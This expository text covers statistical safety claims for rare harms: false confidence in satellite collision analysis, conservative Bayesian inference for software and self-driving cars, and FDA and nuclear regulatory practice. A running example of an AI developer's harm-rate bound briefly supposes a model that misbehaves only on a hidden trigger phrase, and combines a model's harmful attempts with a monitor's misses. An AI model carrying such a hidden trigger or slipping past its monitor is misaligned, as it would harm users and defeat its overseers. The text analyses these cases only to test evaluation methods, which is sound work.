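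Misspecification is the remaining case, and more data of the same kind do not correct it. Haußmann and colleagues separate the error from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the distance between the truth and the best hypothesis in the model, which only a better set of hypotheses can reduce. For example, suppose that the 3,000 trials consist of 300 prompts with ten rewordings each, and that all ten rewordings of a prompt always produce the same result. Only 300 of the trials are then independent, so the bound under a uniform prior should be 0.0099. A model that treats all 3,000 as independent gives 0.0010, and its bound will remain ten times too low however many prompts the developer adds.

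### Satellites that always look safe

In all these examples, the prior or the likelihood was open to criticism. A dispute about satellite collisions raises the possibility that posterior probabilities can mislead even when both look reasonable. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how operators decide whether to move a satellite when tracking data show another object approaching.

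Operators estimate the offset between the two objects at their closest approach, in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. They give the true offset a bell-shaped distribution centred on the estimate, with standard deviation S in each direction. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects. The objects collide if the true offset lies within a disc of radius R around zero, so the collision probability is the share of the distribution inside that disc.

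For a given S, this probability is highest when the estimated offset is exactly zero, and then it equals

1 − exp( −R² / 2S² ).

If the position uncertainty S is ten times the combined size R, the calculated probability of collision cannot exceed 0.5%, whatever the tracking result. The operator will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss, even when they are about to collide. According to Balch and colleagues, ratios above ten are normal, because position uncertainties usually run to hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

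Poorer data can therefore make a pass look safer, which is called *probability dilution*. If the estimated miss distance is five times the combined size, the collision probability peaks at about 1.5% when S is 3.5 times R. It falls to 0.12% when S is 20 times R, and to 0.002% when S is 160 times R. Balch and colleagues observe that the calculation would make sense if S described real movement, because a random push to a satellite on a collision course would probably prevent the collision. But S here describes the operator's uncertainty about where the satellites are, which has no effect on their paths.

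Operators know this and set low alarm thresholds. NASA's conjunction team treated a collision probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. To find how often such an alarm would detect a head-on collision, note that when R is much smaller than S, the collision probability is approximately

(R² / 2S²) × exp( −D² / 2S² ),

where D is the estimated miss distance. If the true offset is zero, D varies only through tracking error, and the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds the threshold T, which happens with probability

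1 − 2T (S/R)²,

or never, if this expression is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give this formula in a slightly more general form. It reproduces the figures that Balch and colleagues obtained by simulation: the alarm detects 91.2% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R and 64.8% when S is twenty times R. Above a ratio of 33.74, it detects none. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the operator gets no warning until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres.

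The Bayesian calculation is correct. It uses a flat prior, which makes every offset in the plane equally likely, and under that prior nearly all passes with such poor data are harmless. The 99.5% describes all passes with similar tracking data, whereas the detection rates describe only the few that end in a collision, which an operator who wants to avoid collisions has good reason to care about.

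### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that the satellite case belongs to a general pattern. Their theorem covers any posterior that has a density of finite height, which includes most of those in practical use. Fix a true parameter value θ, and choose any two numbers α and q between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A that does *not* contain θ and for which

P( posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ q,

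where P refers to repeated data sets with θ fixed. With α = 0.01 and q = 0.99, for example, some false claim receives at least 99% posterior probability in at least 99% of data sets.

To prove this, let η be a number that the posterior density stays below with probability at least q over draws of the data. Let B be a neighbourhood of θ with volume α/η. Whenever the density stays below η, the posterior probability of B is at most η × α/η = α. Let A be everything outside B. Then A does not contain θ, and with probability at least q its posterior probability is at least 1 − α.

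The harm rate gives a simple example of the false claim in the theorem. With a uniform prior and 3,000 trials, the posterior density never exceeds 3,001, so an interval of width 0.000016 always has less than 5% of the posterior probability. If the true rate is 0.0005, the developer will be more than 95% confident, whatever the trials show, that the rate is not between 0.000492 and 0.000508. This claim is false, but probably no one would want to make it.

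In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024), Martin acknowledges that the existence of such claims is in a sense obvious, and that statisticians have largely ignored the theorem partly for this reason. He still considers false confidence a practical problem because, as he explains in the earlier *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), an analyst generally does not know which claims are affected.

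Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one. With poor data, an operator has little reason to believe in a collision, and additivity then requires strong belief in a miss. They propose that, for any false claim, a method should assign a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of data sets. A 1 − α confidence region meets this requirement if one assigns belief 1 − α to every claim the region implies and zero to all others. The region can imply a false claim only if it excludes the true value, which happens with probability at most α. When the data are poor, the region contains both collisions and misses, so the operator assigns zero belief to both.

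Balch and colleagues' theorem shows that a posterior can lack good coverage for some claims at a fixed true value, but Bayesians don't promise such coverage. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that frequentists are right about probabilities for fixed unknowns and Bayesians are wrong. Balch and colleagues concede that it leaves the main Bayesian objection intact, which is that a method can have good frequentist properties and still give plainly unreasonable answers. One example is a bound set by rolling a die.

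### Replies from statisticians and NASA

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the conversion from positions to distance. A flat prior over positions in a plane favours large distances, because a ring of a given width covers more area at a larger radius. They recommend a *confidence distribution*, which looks like a posterior but has correct coverage for the quantity of interest. They build it from the sampling distribution of the estimated distance.

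One simulation compares the methods on two objects that just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00. As the tracking noise increases, the Bayesian probability of a miss rises towards 1. The confidence distribution gives more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of the simulated data sets. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5.0 and noise of 2.5, the confidence distribution assigns 22% to a collision, while the posterior assigns slightly less than 5%. The 90% credible interval, from 2.01 to 9.57, just excludes the true distance, whereas the confidence interval starts at zero.

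This corrects the claim that matters to the operator, but the theorem still applies. Balch and colleagues note that a confidence distribution is still additive, so it must give high confidence to some false claims, such as the claim that the distance lies outside a tiny interval around its true value. Cunen and colleagues limit their main assertion to statements about intervals, for which the coverage holds.

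NASA conjunction analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman agree, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, that a low probability of collision from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe, and their decision table marks such cases "No Conclusion". They still defend the existing practice of leaving the satellite where it is. They argue that manoeuvres carry their own risks, such as stuck thrusters, so an operator should presume a miss until good data indicate otherwise. They add that about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track, and operators already accept that risk.

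They also calculated how often the alternatives would require action, using about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. One day before closest approach, 33 cases met the usual threshold for action, a collision probability of one in 10,000. Replacing each diluted probability with the highest value that better data might plausibly give raised the number to 75. Requiring a 95% confidence region to exclude a collision, similar to what Balch and colleagues propose, raised it to 335. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, later complained that many proposals for replacements cover only the theory and not such practical questions.

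Morris and colleagues, who include two members of the NASA group, have since measured how well the usual threshold detects collisions. With a decision one day ahead, it would detect on average 71% of head-on collisions for one mission, 39% for another and 70% for a third, counting only tracked objects. For the first mission, the sum of the Bayesian collision probabilities had suggested that manoeuvres removed 91% of the risk. They attribute the discrepancy to the flat prior, which gives infinite weight to misses and may not match how often each offset occurs. They tried to estimate a better prior from the Hubble telescope's history, but the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their own implementation. An alternative test, in which a collision is presumed, would detect 99.99% but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

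NASA's defence is reasonable for deciding whether to move a satellite, since "No Conclusion" may be an adequate reason to leave it in its orbit. A developer who wants to claim that a system is safe cannot use the same defence, because "No Conclusion" cannot support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.001.

### One-sided bounds on a harm rate

The theorem's proof uses claims that the true value lies outside a small region, like the claim that two satellites will miss each other. An upper bound on a harm rate is a one-sided claim, so the theorem may be less of a problem for the developer's bound.

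A direct test is to set the system's true harm rate just above the claimed limit, so that the claim is false, and calculate how often the posterior still gives the claim 95% probability. For the uniform prior and a limit of 0.000998, this error occurs only when all 3,000 trials are free of harm, which has a probability of 5%. For Jeffreys' prior and a limit of 0.00064, the probability of the error is 14.7%. For two satellites on a collision course, with position uncertainty ten times their combined size, it is 100%. Harm rates further above the limit are easier to detect. At a rate of 0.002, the uniform prior supports a limit of 0.001 in 0.25% of samples.

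Martin's *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) explains the contrast and gives a general condition under which a claim is free of false confidence. The standard example is a claim that an unknown lies on one side of a straight boundary. With a bell-shaped likelihood and a flat prior, if the true value lies on the boundary, the claim's posterior probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 95% in exactly 5% of data sets. A claim that the unknown lies outside a rounded region covers everything on the far side of such a boundary and more, so its posterior probability is always higher. In Martin's example, an unknown point in a plane lies at distance 1 from the origin, and the noise also has size 1. The posterior probability that the distance exceeds 1 never falls below 0.6. This is the satellite formula with S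 = R. Martin suspects that all claims with curved boundaries produce at least mild false confidence, but he has not proved it.

His proof does not strictly apply to a clean sample, where the estimate is the lowest possible value and the likelihood is not bell-shaped. Another of his examples shows that a lower limit on an unknown can itself create false confidence, but in that example the flat prior pushes the posterior towards values that are too high. The same happens with harm rates. If the true rate is 0.00001, a developer who starts with a uniform prior and runs 3,000 trials will always end up at least 97% confident that the rate is higher than that. This error overstates the danger, so it does not undermine an upper bound.

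A prior that favours very low rates can still produce a badly misleading upper bound. With a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, for example, 3,000 clean trials give a 95% bound of 0.00019, but a system with a rate just above that would produce 3,000 clean trials about 56% of the time. In this one-parameter problem, the bound is misleading because of the prior, which the reader can inspect and reject; additivity alone does not make it misleading.

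The protection weakens when the harm rate depends on several unknowns. Carmichael and Williams found only moderate false confidence for a single parameter, but much more for products and ratios. Their most extreme case was the ratio of two averages with true values of 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio was 10. With 100 noisy measurements of each average, the posterior gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of at most 5% in more than 80% of data sets. A developer who multiplies the probability that a model attempts something harmful by the probability that a monitor misses it is also working with a product, and should check the resulting bound by simulation at fixed values of both probabilities.

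A claim that the harm rate is at most ε can have the same structure as the satellite claim. Suppose that a model misbehaves on exactly one phrase out of a million, and nobody knows which. A developer with a uniform prior over phrases is 99.9% confident, before any testing, that the trigger is not among the 1,000 phrases that customers will use. Even if the trigger is among them, weak tests will hardly change that confidence. The claim that customers will see no harm is one-sided in the harm rate, but it is equivalent to the claim that the trigger lies outside a small set of phrases. A posterior over many detailed world models can have the same structure if only a few of the models predict harm.

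## Very rare harms and partial prior knowledge

For a harm as serious as a plane crash, a risk level of 0.001 is far too high. The usual figure for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. At that level, the zero-failure bound requires far more trials than anyone can run. Two papers from 1993 calculate how far testing falls short. Later work tries to reduce the shortfall with a Bayesian method that uses only the part of a prior the developer can defend.

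### How long a test would take

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, a computer that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

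One failure is weak evidence about an average. Suppose the testers want to distinguish this computer from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good one and about a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. They then have to wait for three failures, which takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies. Using the zero-failure bound takes just as long, because a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour at 95% confidence requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without failure.

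Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so faster testing would save little time.

Some engineers hoped instead to extrapolate from the failure rate, which tends to fall as testers find and fix bugs. A *reliability growth model* projects that trend forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

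The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the versions vote on every output, and each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 10⁻². Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. For very reliable versions, no feasible experiment could show independence. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test will most likely produce no joint failures.

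### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They give the failure rate per hour a flat prior and suppose that the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. Averaging over the posterior gives

P( no failure in the next t hours ) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a period without failure justifies even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. For example, an observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the next billion will be the same.

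The result is almost the same for separate trials. With a uniform prior, after 3,000 clean trials, the probability that the next m trials are also clean is 3,001/(3,001 + m). This probability is one half for the next 3,001 trials and 0.3% for the next million.

A stronger prior could support a longer prediction, so Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong it would have to be. In their example, the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants a 50% chance that it will run for another million. They use gamma distributions, which play the same role for rates per hour as beta distributions do for yes-or-no trials. Their examples show that the observer must already be nearly that confident before the test. Under one prior that is just sufficient, the chance of lasting a million hours is 45.8% before the test and 50% after it. Under another, the chance starts at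 49.9%.

### The least favourable prior

Developers can seldom justify a complete prior, but they might be able to argue for a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.0001. Many priors fit that statement, and picking one for convenience can add beliefs that nobody argued for. For example, a Beta(1, 23025) prior gives the required 90%, but it also implies that the chance of a harm rate above 0.001 is about one in ten billion.

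*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this choice. The assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then considers all the priors consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest posterior probability that any of them gives the claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that for a single belief of this kind, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. Suppose the developer claims that p ≤ 0.001 and sees n clean trials. The worst prior puts its 90% at exactly 0.0001, because that is the permitted rate at which clean trials are least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but clean trials are as likely as they can be for a false claim. Any weight between the two points would count in the claim's favour, so the worst prior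 has none there. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999^n / ( 0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n ).

After 1,000 clean trials, the confidence is 0.957. If 900 of 1,000 systems have a harm rate of 0.0001 and the other 100 have a rate just above 0.001, about 814 of the safer systems and 37 of the others will have clean records after 1,000 trials each. The safer systems then make up 95.7% of the systems with clean records. The developer reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean trials, whereas the zero-failure confidence bound requires 2,995.

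Most of this confidence comes from the prior, which gave the claim a 90% probability before the first trial. The trials only had to roughly double the odds in its favour. The table shows how the number of trials needed depends on the initial belief, and how often a system with a rate just above 0.001 would pass.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001 | Chance that a system just above 0.001 passes |
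|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 0.3% |

If the prior confidence is below about 56%, the conservative method needs more trials than the zero-failure bound. Even strong prior confidence does not make it practical to demonstrate the lowest failure rates by testing. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than required, Butler and Finelli's 10,000 computers would have to run without failure for about 95 years instead of 342.

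The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the stated belief. If the developer claims that p ≤ 0.00005, the worst prior puts all its weight above that figure, so no number of clean trials can support the claim.

If the assessor allows that p might be zero, a single harm event permanently reduces the confidence to zero, because the worst prior places the whole 90% at p = 0 and the event rules that value out. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second belief, a lower limit on the rate, which for a car might reflect tyre or engine failures that no software could prevent. If the developer in the running example can argue that p is at least one in a million, one harm event raises the required number of trials from 830 to about 7,660. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires about 4,740 trials with one harm event.

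### Miles on the road

Zhao and colleagues developed these results to assess self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had used the equivalent of the zero-failure bound to calculate that self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

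The advantage disappears once there are fatalities. After one fatality, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 fatal events per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior but 3.9 billion under the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. After 43 fatalities, supporting a claim of at most 8.72 per billion requires 6.4 billion miles under the uniform prior and 79 billion under the conservative method. Under the worst prior in these cases, safe cars are almost perfect, so each fatality is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

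All these figures assume that miles are independent and that the car does not change. But developers update their software continually, and report how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues advise against extrapolating the falling rate of takeovers to support a safety claim. Takeovers depend partly on how alert the human driver is, and drivers may grow less alert as the software improves. A downward trend also does not mean that every update is an improvement, so it gives little assurance about the version now on the road. Zhao and colleagues have extended the method to updated cars and new cities, where any doubt that the change is harmless usually means that more miles must be driven.

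### A worst case for one question only

Assumptions that look cautious can easily give an optimistic answer, because the worst prior depends on the quantity the assessor wants to know. Suppose the assessor holds the 90% belief from the running example, sees 100 clean trials, and wants the probability of harm in the next trial. The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 10% at a harm rate of about 0.0104, since a more dangerous system adds more to the average.

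An assessor who regards that prior as cautious might reuse it to calculate the confidence that p ≤ 0.001. The result is 96%, but the true worst case is only 91%. The clean record counts heavily against a rate of 0.0104, because a system with that rate would probably have caused harm within 100 trials, whereas one with a rate just above 0.001 would probably have caused none.

The opposite mistake is to take the prior that is worst for the claim p ≤ 0.001 and use it to calculate the probability of harm in the next trial. This gives 0.00018, although the worst case is 0.00049. Zhao and colleagues found both errors in their road-testing examples and warn that such errors are always optimistic, because the true worst case is by definition the least favourable answer.

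### Correlated trials

The worst case also depends on the likelihood, which so far has assumed independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt independence. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. This equals the overall failure rate if trials are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster and long runs without failure become more likely. At the extreme, a system fails either in every trial or in none, so one with an overall failure rate of 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of trials.

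A little doubt is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 1% chance that trials are positively correlated. The worst prior assigns this 1% to systems of the extreme kind with a rate just above 0.001. As clean trials accumulate, the confidence that p ≤ 0.001 rises to about 98% at 4,500 trials and then falls. It drops below 95% after about 15,600 trials and to 38% after 50,000.

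Confidence declines because a system with a harm rate of 0.0001 should have caused about five harm events in 50,000 independent trials. Their absence suggests that something else explains the clean record, such as the tests that are too easy or the checks that miss failures that Salako and Zhao mention. In their example, an assessor starts with 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The assessor's confidence rises and falls in the same way.

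Two kinds of evidence can prevent the decline. If the assessor's 90% belief is that the software has no faults, the assessor would expect a clean record of any length, and confidence in the running example rises towards 98.9%. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief possible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a car. A few isolated failures also help, because they show that the trials are not perfectly correlated. After enough further trials, a record with some failures can therefore justify more confidence than a clean one.

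### Failures recorded without their type

Incomplete records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and some logs record only that it failed, not which way. Salako and Muhammad assume that the logs correctly record whether each decision was a failure, so their results do not cover failures that were never noticed.

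Knowing the type of failure makes a difference only once a failure has occurred. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails once. An assessor who does not know the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to return to 95%. One who knows the type needs about 10 trillion if they believe that both types occur at some minimum rate, and no number is enough without that belief.

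Knowing a failure's type lowers confidence because the worst prior can then depend on that type. If the failure was a missed danger, the worst prior can be one under which reliable monitors only ever raise false alarms, so this one must be unreliable. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure cannot consider that possibility. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every way of dividing the failures between the two types and report the lowest.

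Salako and Muhammad use the same reasoning to answer Popov, who had compared the conservative method with a Bayesian analysis that distinguished a car's operating modes and found that the conservative method was sometimes more optimistic. They reply that the method's guarantee covers only priors combined with the same evidence and the same statistical model. This is correct, but it means that "conservative" describes only the choice of prior.

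### Where the 90% comes from

As with any informative prior, the assessor must justify the number that replaces the missing trials. One possible source is the record of a development method, which Littlewood and Strigini had already questioned. If a method has produced n products and all n met their requirement, a uniform prior gives the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. Eight successes out of eight would give 90%, but only if each of the eight had been shown to meet a very strict requirement and the new product resembled them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software, and thought that strong claims for particular methods usually had little evidence to support them.

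Strigini is also a co-author of the road-testing study, which proposes much the same source. Zhao and colleagues would start from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved as safe as intended over long operation, then reduce it to allow for doubts about the data. For self-driving cars, they see the most promise in simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods without relying on machine learning. They also point out that a company needs considerable confidence in its cars before it tests them on public roads. This is a good reason to ask the company for its figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is right.

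Salako and Muhammad defend expert judgment more directly. Formal procedures for questioning experts, such as those used in American nuclear risk studies, are meant to make the judgment open to inspection and less prone to bias, not to find a uniquely correct prior. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each.

This is a reasonable defence of asking for one number instead of a whole distribution, because a critic can see exactly what to dispute. It does not justify 90% for any particular system, and Zhao and colleagues agree that how to support sufficiently strong priors still needs investigation. If a regulator accepts only 50%, the same 1,000 clean trials support the claim with 71% confidence instead of 95.7%.

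## What medical-device, nuclear and aviation regulators accept

To get a safety-critical product approved, a company must persuade a regulator that its prior, its trials or its engineering practice is good enough. American medical regulators accept Bayesian analyses, but usually also want to know how often the analysis would approve a bad product. Nuclear risk analysts routinely use Bayesian estimates. Aviation authorities set a stricter probability limit than medical or nuclear regulators would normally demand of a single component, but do not require statistical evidence that software meets it.

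### Borrowed data in medical trials

In its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains why priors suit medical devices. Manufacturers tend to improve devices in small steps, and the devices' effects are usually physical and local, so results from one generation often help predict results for the next. A manufacturer with good earlier data may therefore be able to run a smaller or shorter trial.

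A safety claim under this guidance can be a credible bound. If a device could kill or seriously disable a patient, the manufacturer states in advance a target for the rate of such events and the required probability that the true rate is below it. FDA mentions 90%, 95% and 99% as reasonable values for this probability. In a small illustration, the prior gives a 38% chance that the rate of a serious adverse event exceeds 0.4. After one event in ten patients, that chance falls to about 4%.

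FDA rarely treats patients in an old study as exchangeable with patients in a new one. Manufacturers more often assume that the studies are exchangeable, using a *hierarchical model* in which each study has its own event rate and all the rates come from a common distribution. The old studies then have more influence on the estimate of the new rate if their results are similar to the new study's. To support this assumption, clinicians should have no reason to expect the new rate to be higher or lower than the old ones, and engineers should be satisfied that design changes will not significantly alter performance. An AI developer who has trained a new version to be safer would expect a lower rate, and so could not make this assumption unless a model could account for the expected difference.

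The manufacturer has to justify the prior. FDA wants to agree on it before the trial starts, and recommends including unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. It warns that a prior based on expert opinion could delay or jeopardise approval if advisory panel members disagree with the experts. This is more demanding than the conservative Bayesian method, where an assessor's 90% confidence may rest on expert judgment.

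FDA also recommends that the claim's prior probability be lower than the posterior probability required for success. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean trials of an earlier version and wants to show with 95% posterior probability that a new version's harm rate is at most 0.001. If the developer starts from a uniform prior and counts the old trials in full, the claim already has a probability of 95.0% before anyone tests the new version. The same problem arises when companies use adult data to support a drug for children. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA points out that, without discounting, the adult results would often meet the success criterion whatever happened in the children's trial.

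The draft describes several ways to discount old data. A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the developer's 3,000 clean trials count as 1,500. A *mixture prior* is a weighted average of a prior based on the old data and a vague one. If the new results conflict with the old data, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the vague prior, so the old data count for less.

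For rare harms, this automatic correction can fail. If the developer gives equal weight to the old record and a uniform prior, the claim has a prior probability of 48%, well below the 95% required. After 1,000 clean trials of the new version, the weight on the old record rises from 50% to 99.9%, and the probability of the claim rises to 98.1%. But even if the new version's harm rate is 0.001, several times what the old record suggests, it has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 clean trials, which would show no conflict with the old results. The power prior is less flexible but more demanding here. It requires 1,494 clean trials, and a new version at the 0.001 limit would pass 22% of the time.

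### Why FDA asks for simulated error rates

The 37% in this example is what FDA calls the *type I error rate*, the probability of approving a product that should be rejected. FDA recommends that manufacturers calculate it, usually by simulating many trials of a device whose true event rate is at the limit and counting how many trials succeed. In its 2010 guidance, FDA acknowledges that a "pure" Bayesian need not care about this number. FDA asks for it partly because regulators traditionally control this error, and partly because some statisticians think Bayesian methods should also have good frequentist properties.

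FDA may accept a higher error rate than usual when a manufacturer has good prior data. How much higher depends mainly on FDA's confidence in those data. If the error rate is still too high, the manufacturer can require a higher posterior probability, enrol more patients or discount the old data further. The guidance also lists other ways to calculate the error rate, such as averaging it over all unacceptable event rates, weighted by the prior. The choice of calculation makes a large difference for the developer's mixture prior.

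| Question about the developer's design | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often would a version with a harm rate just above 0.001 pass? | 37% |
| How often would a version above 0.001 pass, averaged over the prior? | 1.3% |
| If the prior is right, what share of passing versions are above 0.001? | 1.9% |

The average is low because the uniform component puts most of its weight on very high harm rates, where almost no system would pass. A regulator who wants protection against a slightly substandard system would find the 37% more relevant. The last figure is one minus the posterior probability of the claim.

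The 2026 draft gives this Bayesian figure a larger role. FDA distinguishes designs that control the type I error rate, which companies typically set at 2.5%, from designs whose success criterion is based directly on the posterior probability. Controlling the error rate may suit trials that use Bayesian methods mainly to adapt as results arrive, or that start from a vague prior. Using the posterior probability can be appropriate when the prior accurately summarises relevant outside data. FDA then wants to know, among other things, how often a conclusion that the drug works would be correct.

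That proportion depends on which products companies actually test. FDA therefore recommends simulating trials with true values drawn from several *design priors*, while keeping the protocol's *analysis prior*. If half of the developer's new versions had a harm rate of 0.0001 and half had a rate of 0.0012, about 90% of the better versions and 30% of the worse ones would pass. A quarter of the passing versions would be above the limit, compared with the 1.9% that the analysis prior implies.

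*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) argues that the draft guidance permits Bayesian methods but also expects companies to justify their designs through explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors and advance evaluation of how the design will perform. Neither the draft nor the older guidance for devices is binding.

Another safeguard is to express the influence of a prior as a number of borrowed patients. In the 2010 guidance, FDA calculates an *effective sample size*,

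ESS = n × V₁ / V₂,

where n is the size of the new trial, V₁ is the posterior variance with a vague prior, and V₂ is the variance with the proposed prior. Subtracting n gives the number of borrowed patients. If this exceeds n, the prior may be too influential.

The formula works less well for a clean record. If the developer counts the 3,000 old trials in full and then sees 1,000 clean new ones, the formula gives about 15,000 borrowed trials, five times too many. For common events, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials, but for a clean record it is inversely proportional to the square of that number. Quadrupling the total from 1,000 to 4,000 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 16. The formula still correctly shows that the prior is too influential.

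### Approved products

Bayesian evidence has supported approvals for decades. A trial of INTERFIX, a spinal implant, used patients' earlier results to predict their later ones, which justified stopping the trial early. In July 2002, FDA approved InFUSE, a bone graft used with a metal cage to fuse vertebrae. The agency refers manufacturers to the InFUSE *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for reporting credible intervals.

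A more recent example is REBYOTA, a biological product approved in 2022 to prevent repeated infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. The published estimates were success rates of 70.6% with REBYOTA and 57.5% with placebo, and a 99.1% probability that REBYOTA was more effective. A trial large enough to detect a difference of 13 percentage points in success rates can still be much too small to bound the rate of a rare serious harm, and the 2026 draft treats the collection of safety data as a separate objective.

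### Failure rates in nuclear risk models

In nuclear regulation, a *probabilistic risk assessment* combines the failure rates of pumps, valves, generators and other equipment to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. Regulators therefore rarely need a bound on one component alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) covers both Bayesian and frequentist methods for estimating component failure rates.

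Analysts generally use Bayesian methods to estimate the risk model's inputs. They can draw a value from each component's posterior, calculate the plant's accident frequency from those values, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of that frequency. Confidence bounds are harder to combine, as the earlier example of ten components showed. Frequentist methods are useful for checking the model, for instance by testing whether a failure rate is constant over time or whether data from different plants can be pooled.

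When analysts have no relevant prior data, they often default to Jeffreys' prior, which for a failure rate per hour acts like half a failure in zero hours. If they know the average rate across the industry but are unsure how well it applies to a particular plant, they can use a *constrained noninformative prior*, which keeps the industry average but is otherwise deliberately vague. For an industry average of m failures per hour, this prior is a gamma distribution that acts like half a failure in 1/(2m) hours.

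Suppose pumps of a certain type fail on average once in 100,000 hours across the industry. The constrained prior then acts like half a failure in 50,000 hours. A plant runs its own pumps for 20,000 hours and has k failures. The posterior mean is (k + 0.5)/20,000 with Jeffreys' prior and (k + 0.5)/70,000 with the constrained prior. If no pump fails, these means are 2.5 and 0.7 failures per 100,000 hours. The table gives the 95% upper bounds, also per 100,000 hours.

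| Failures in 20,000 hours | Confidence bound | Jeffreys' prior | Constrained prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 23.7 | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 49.2 | 14.1 |

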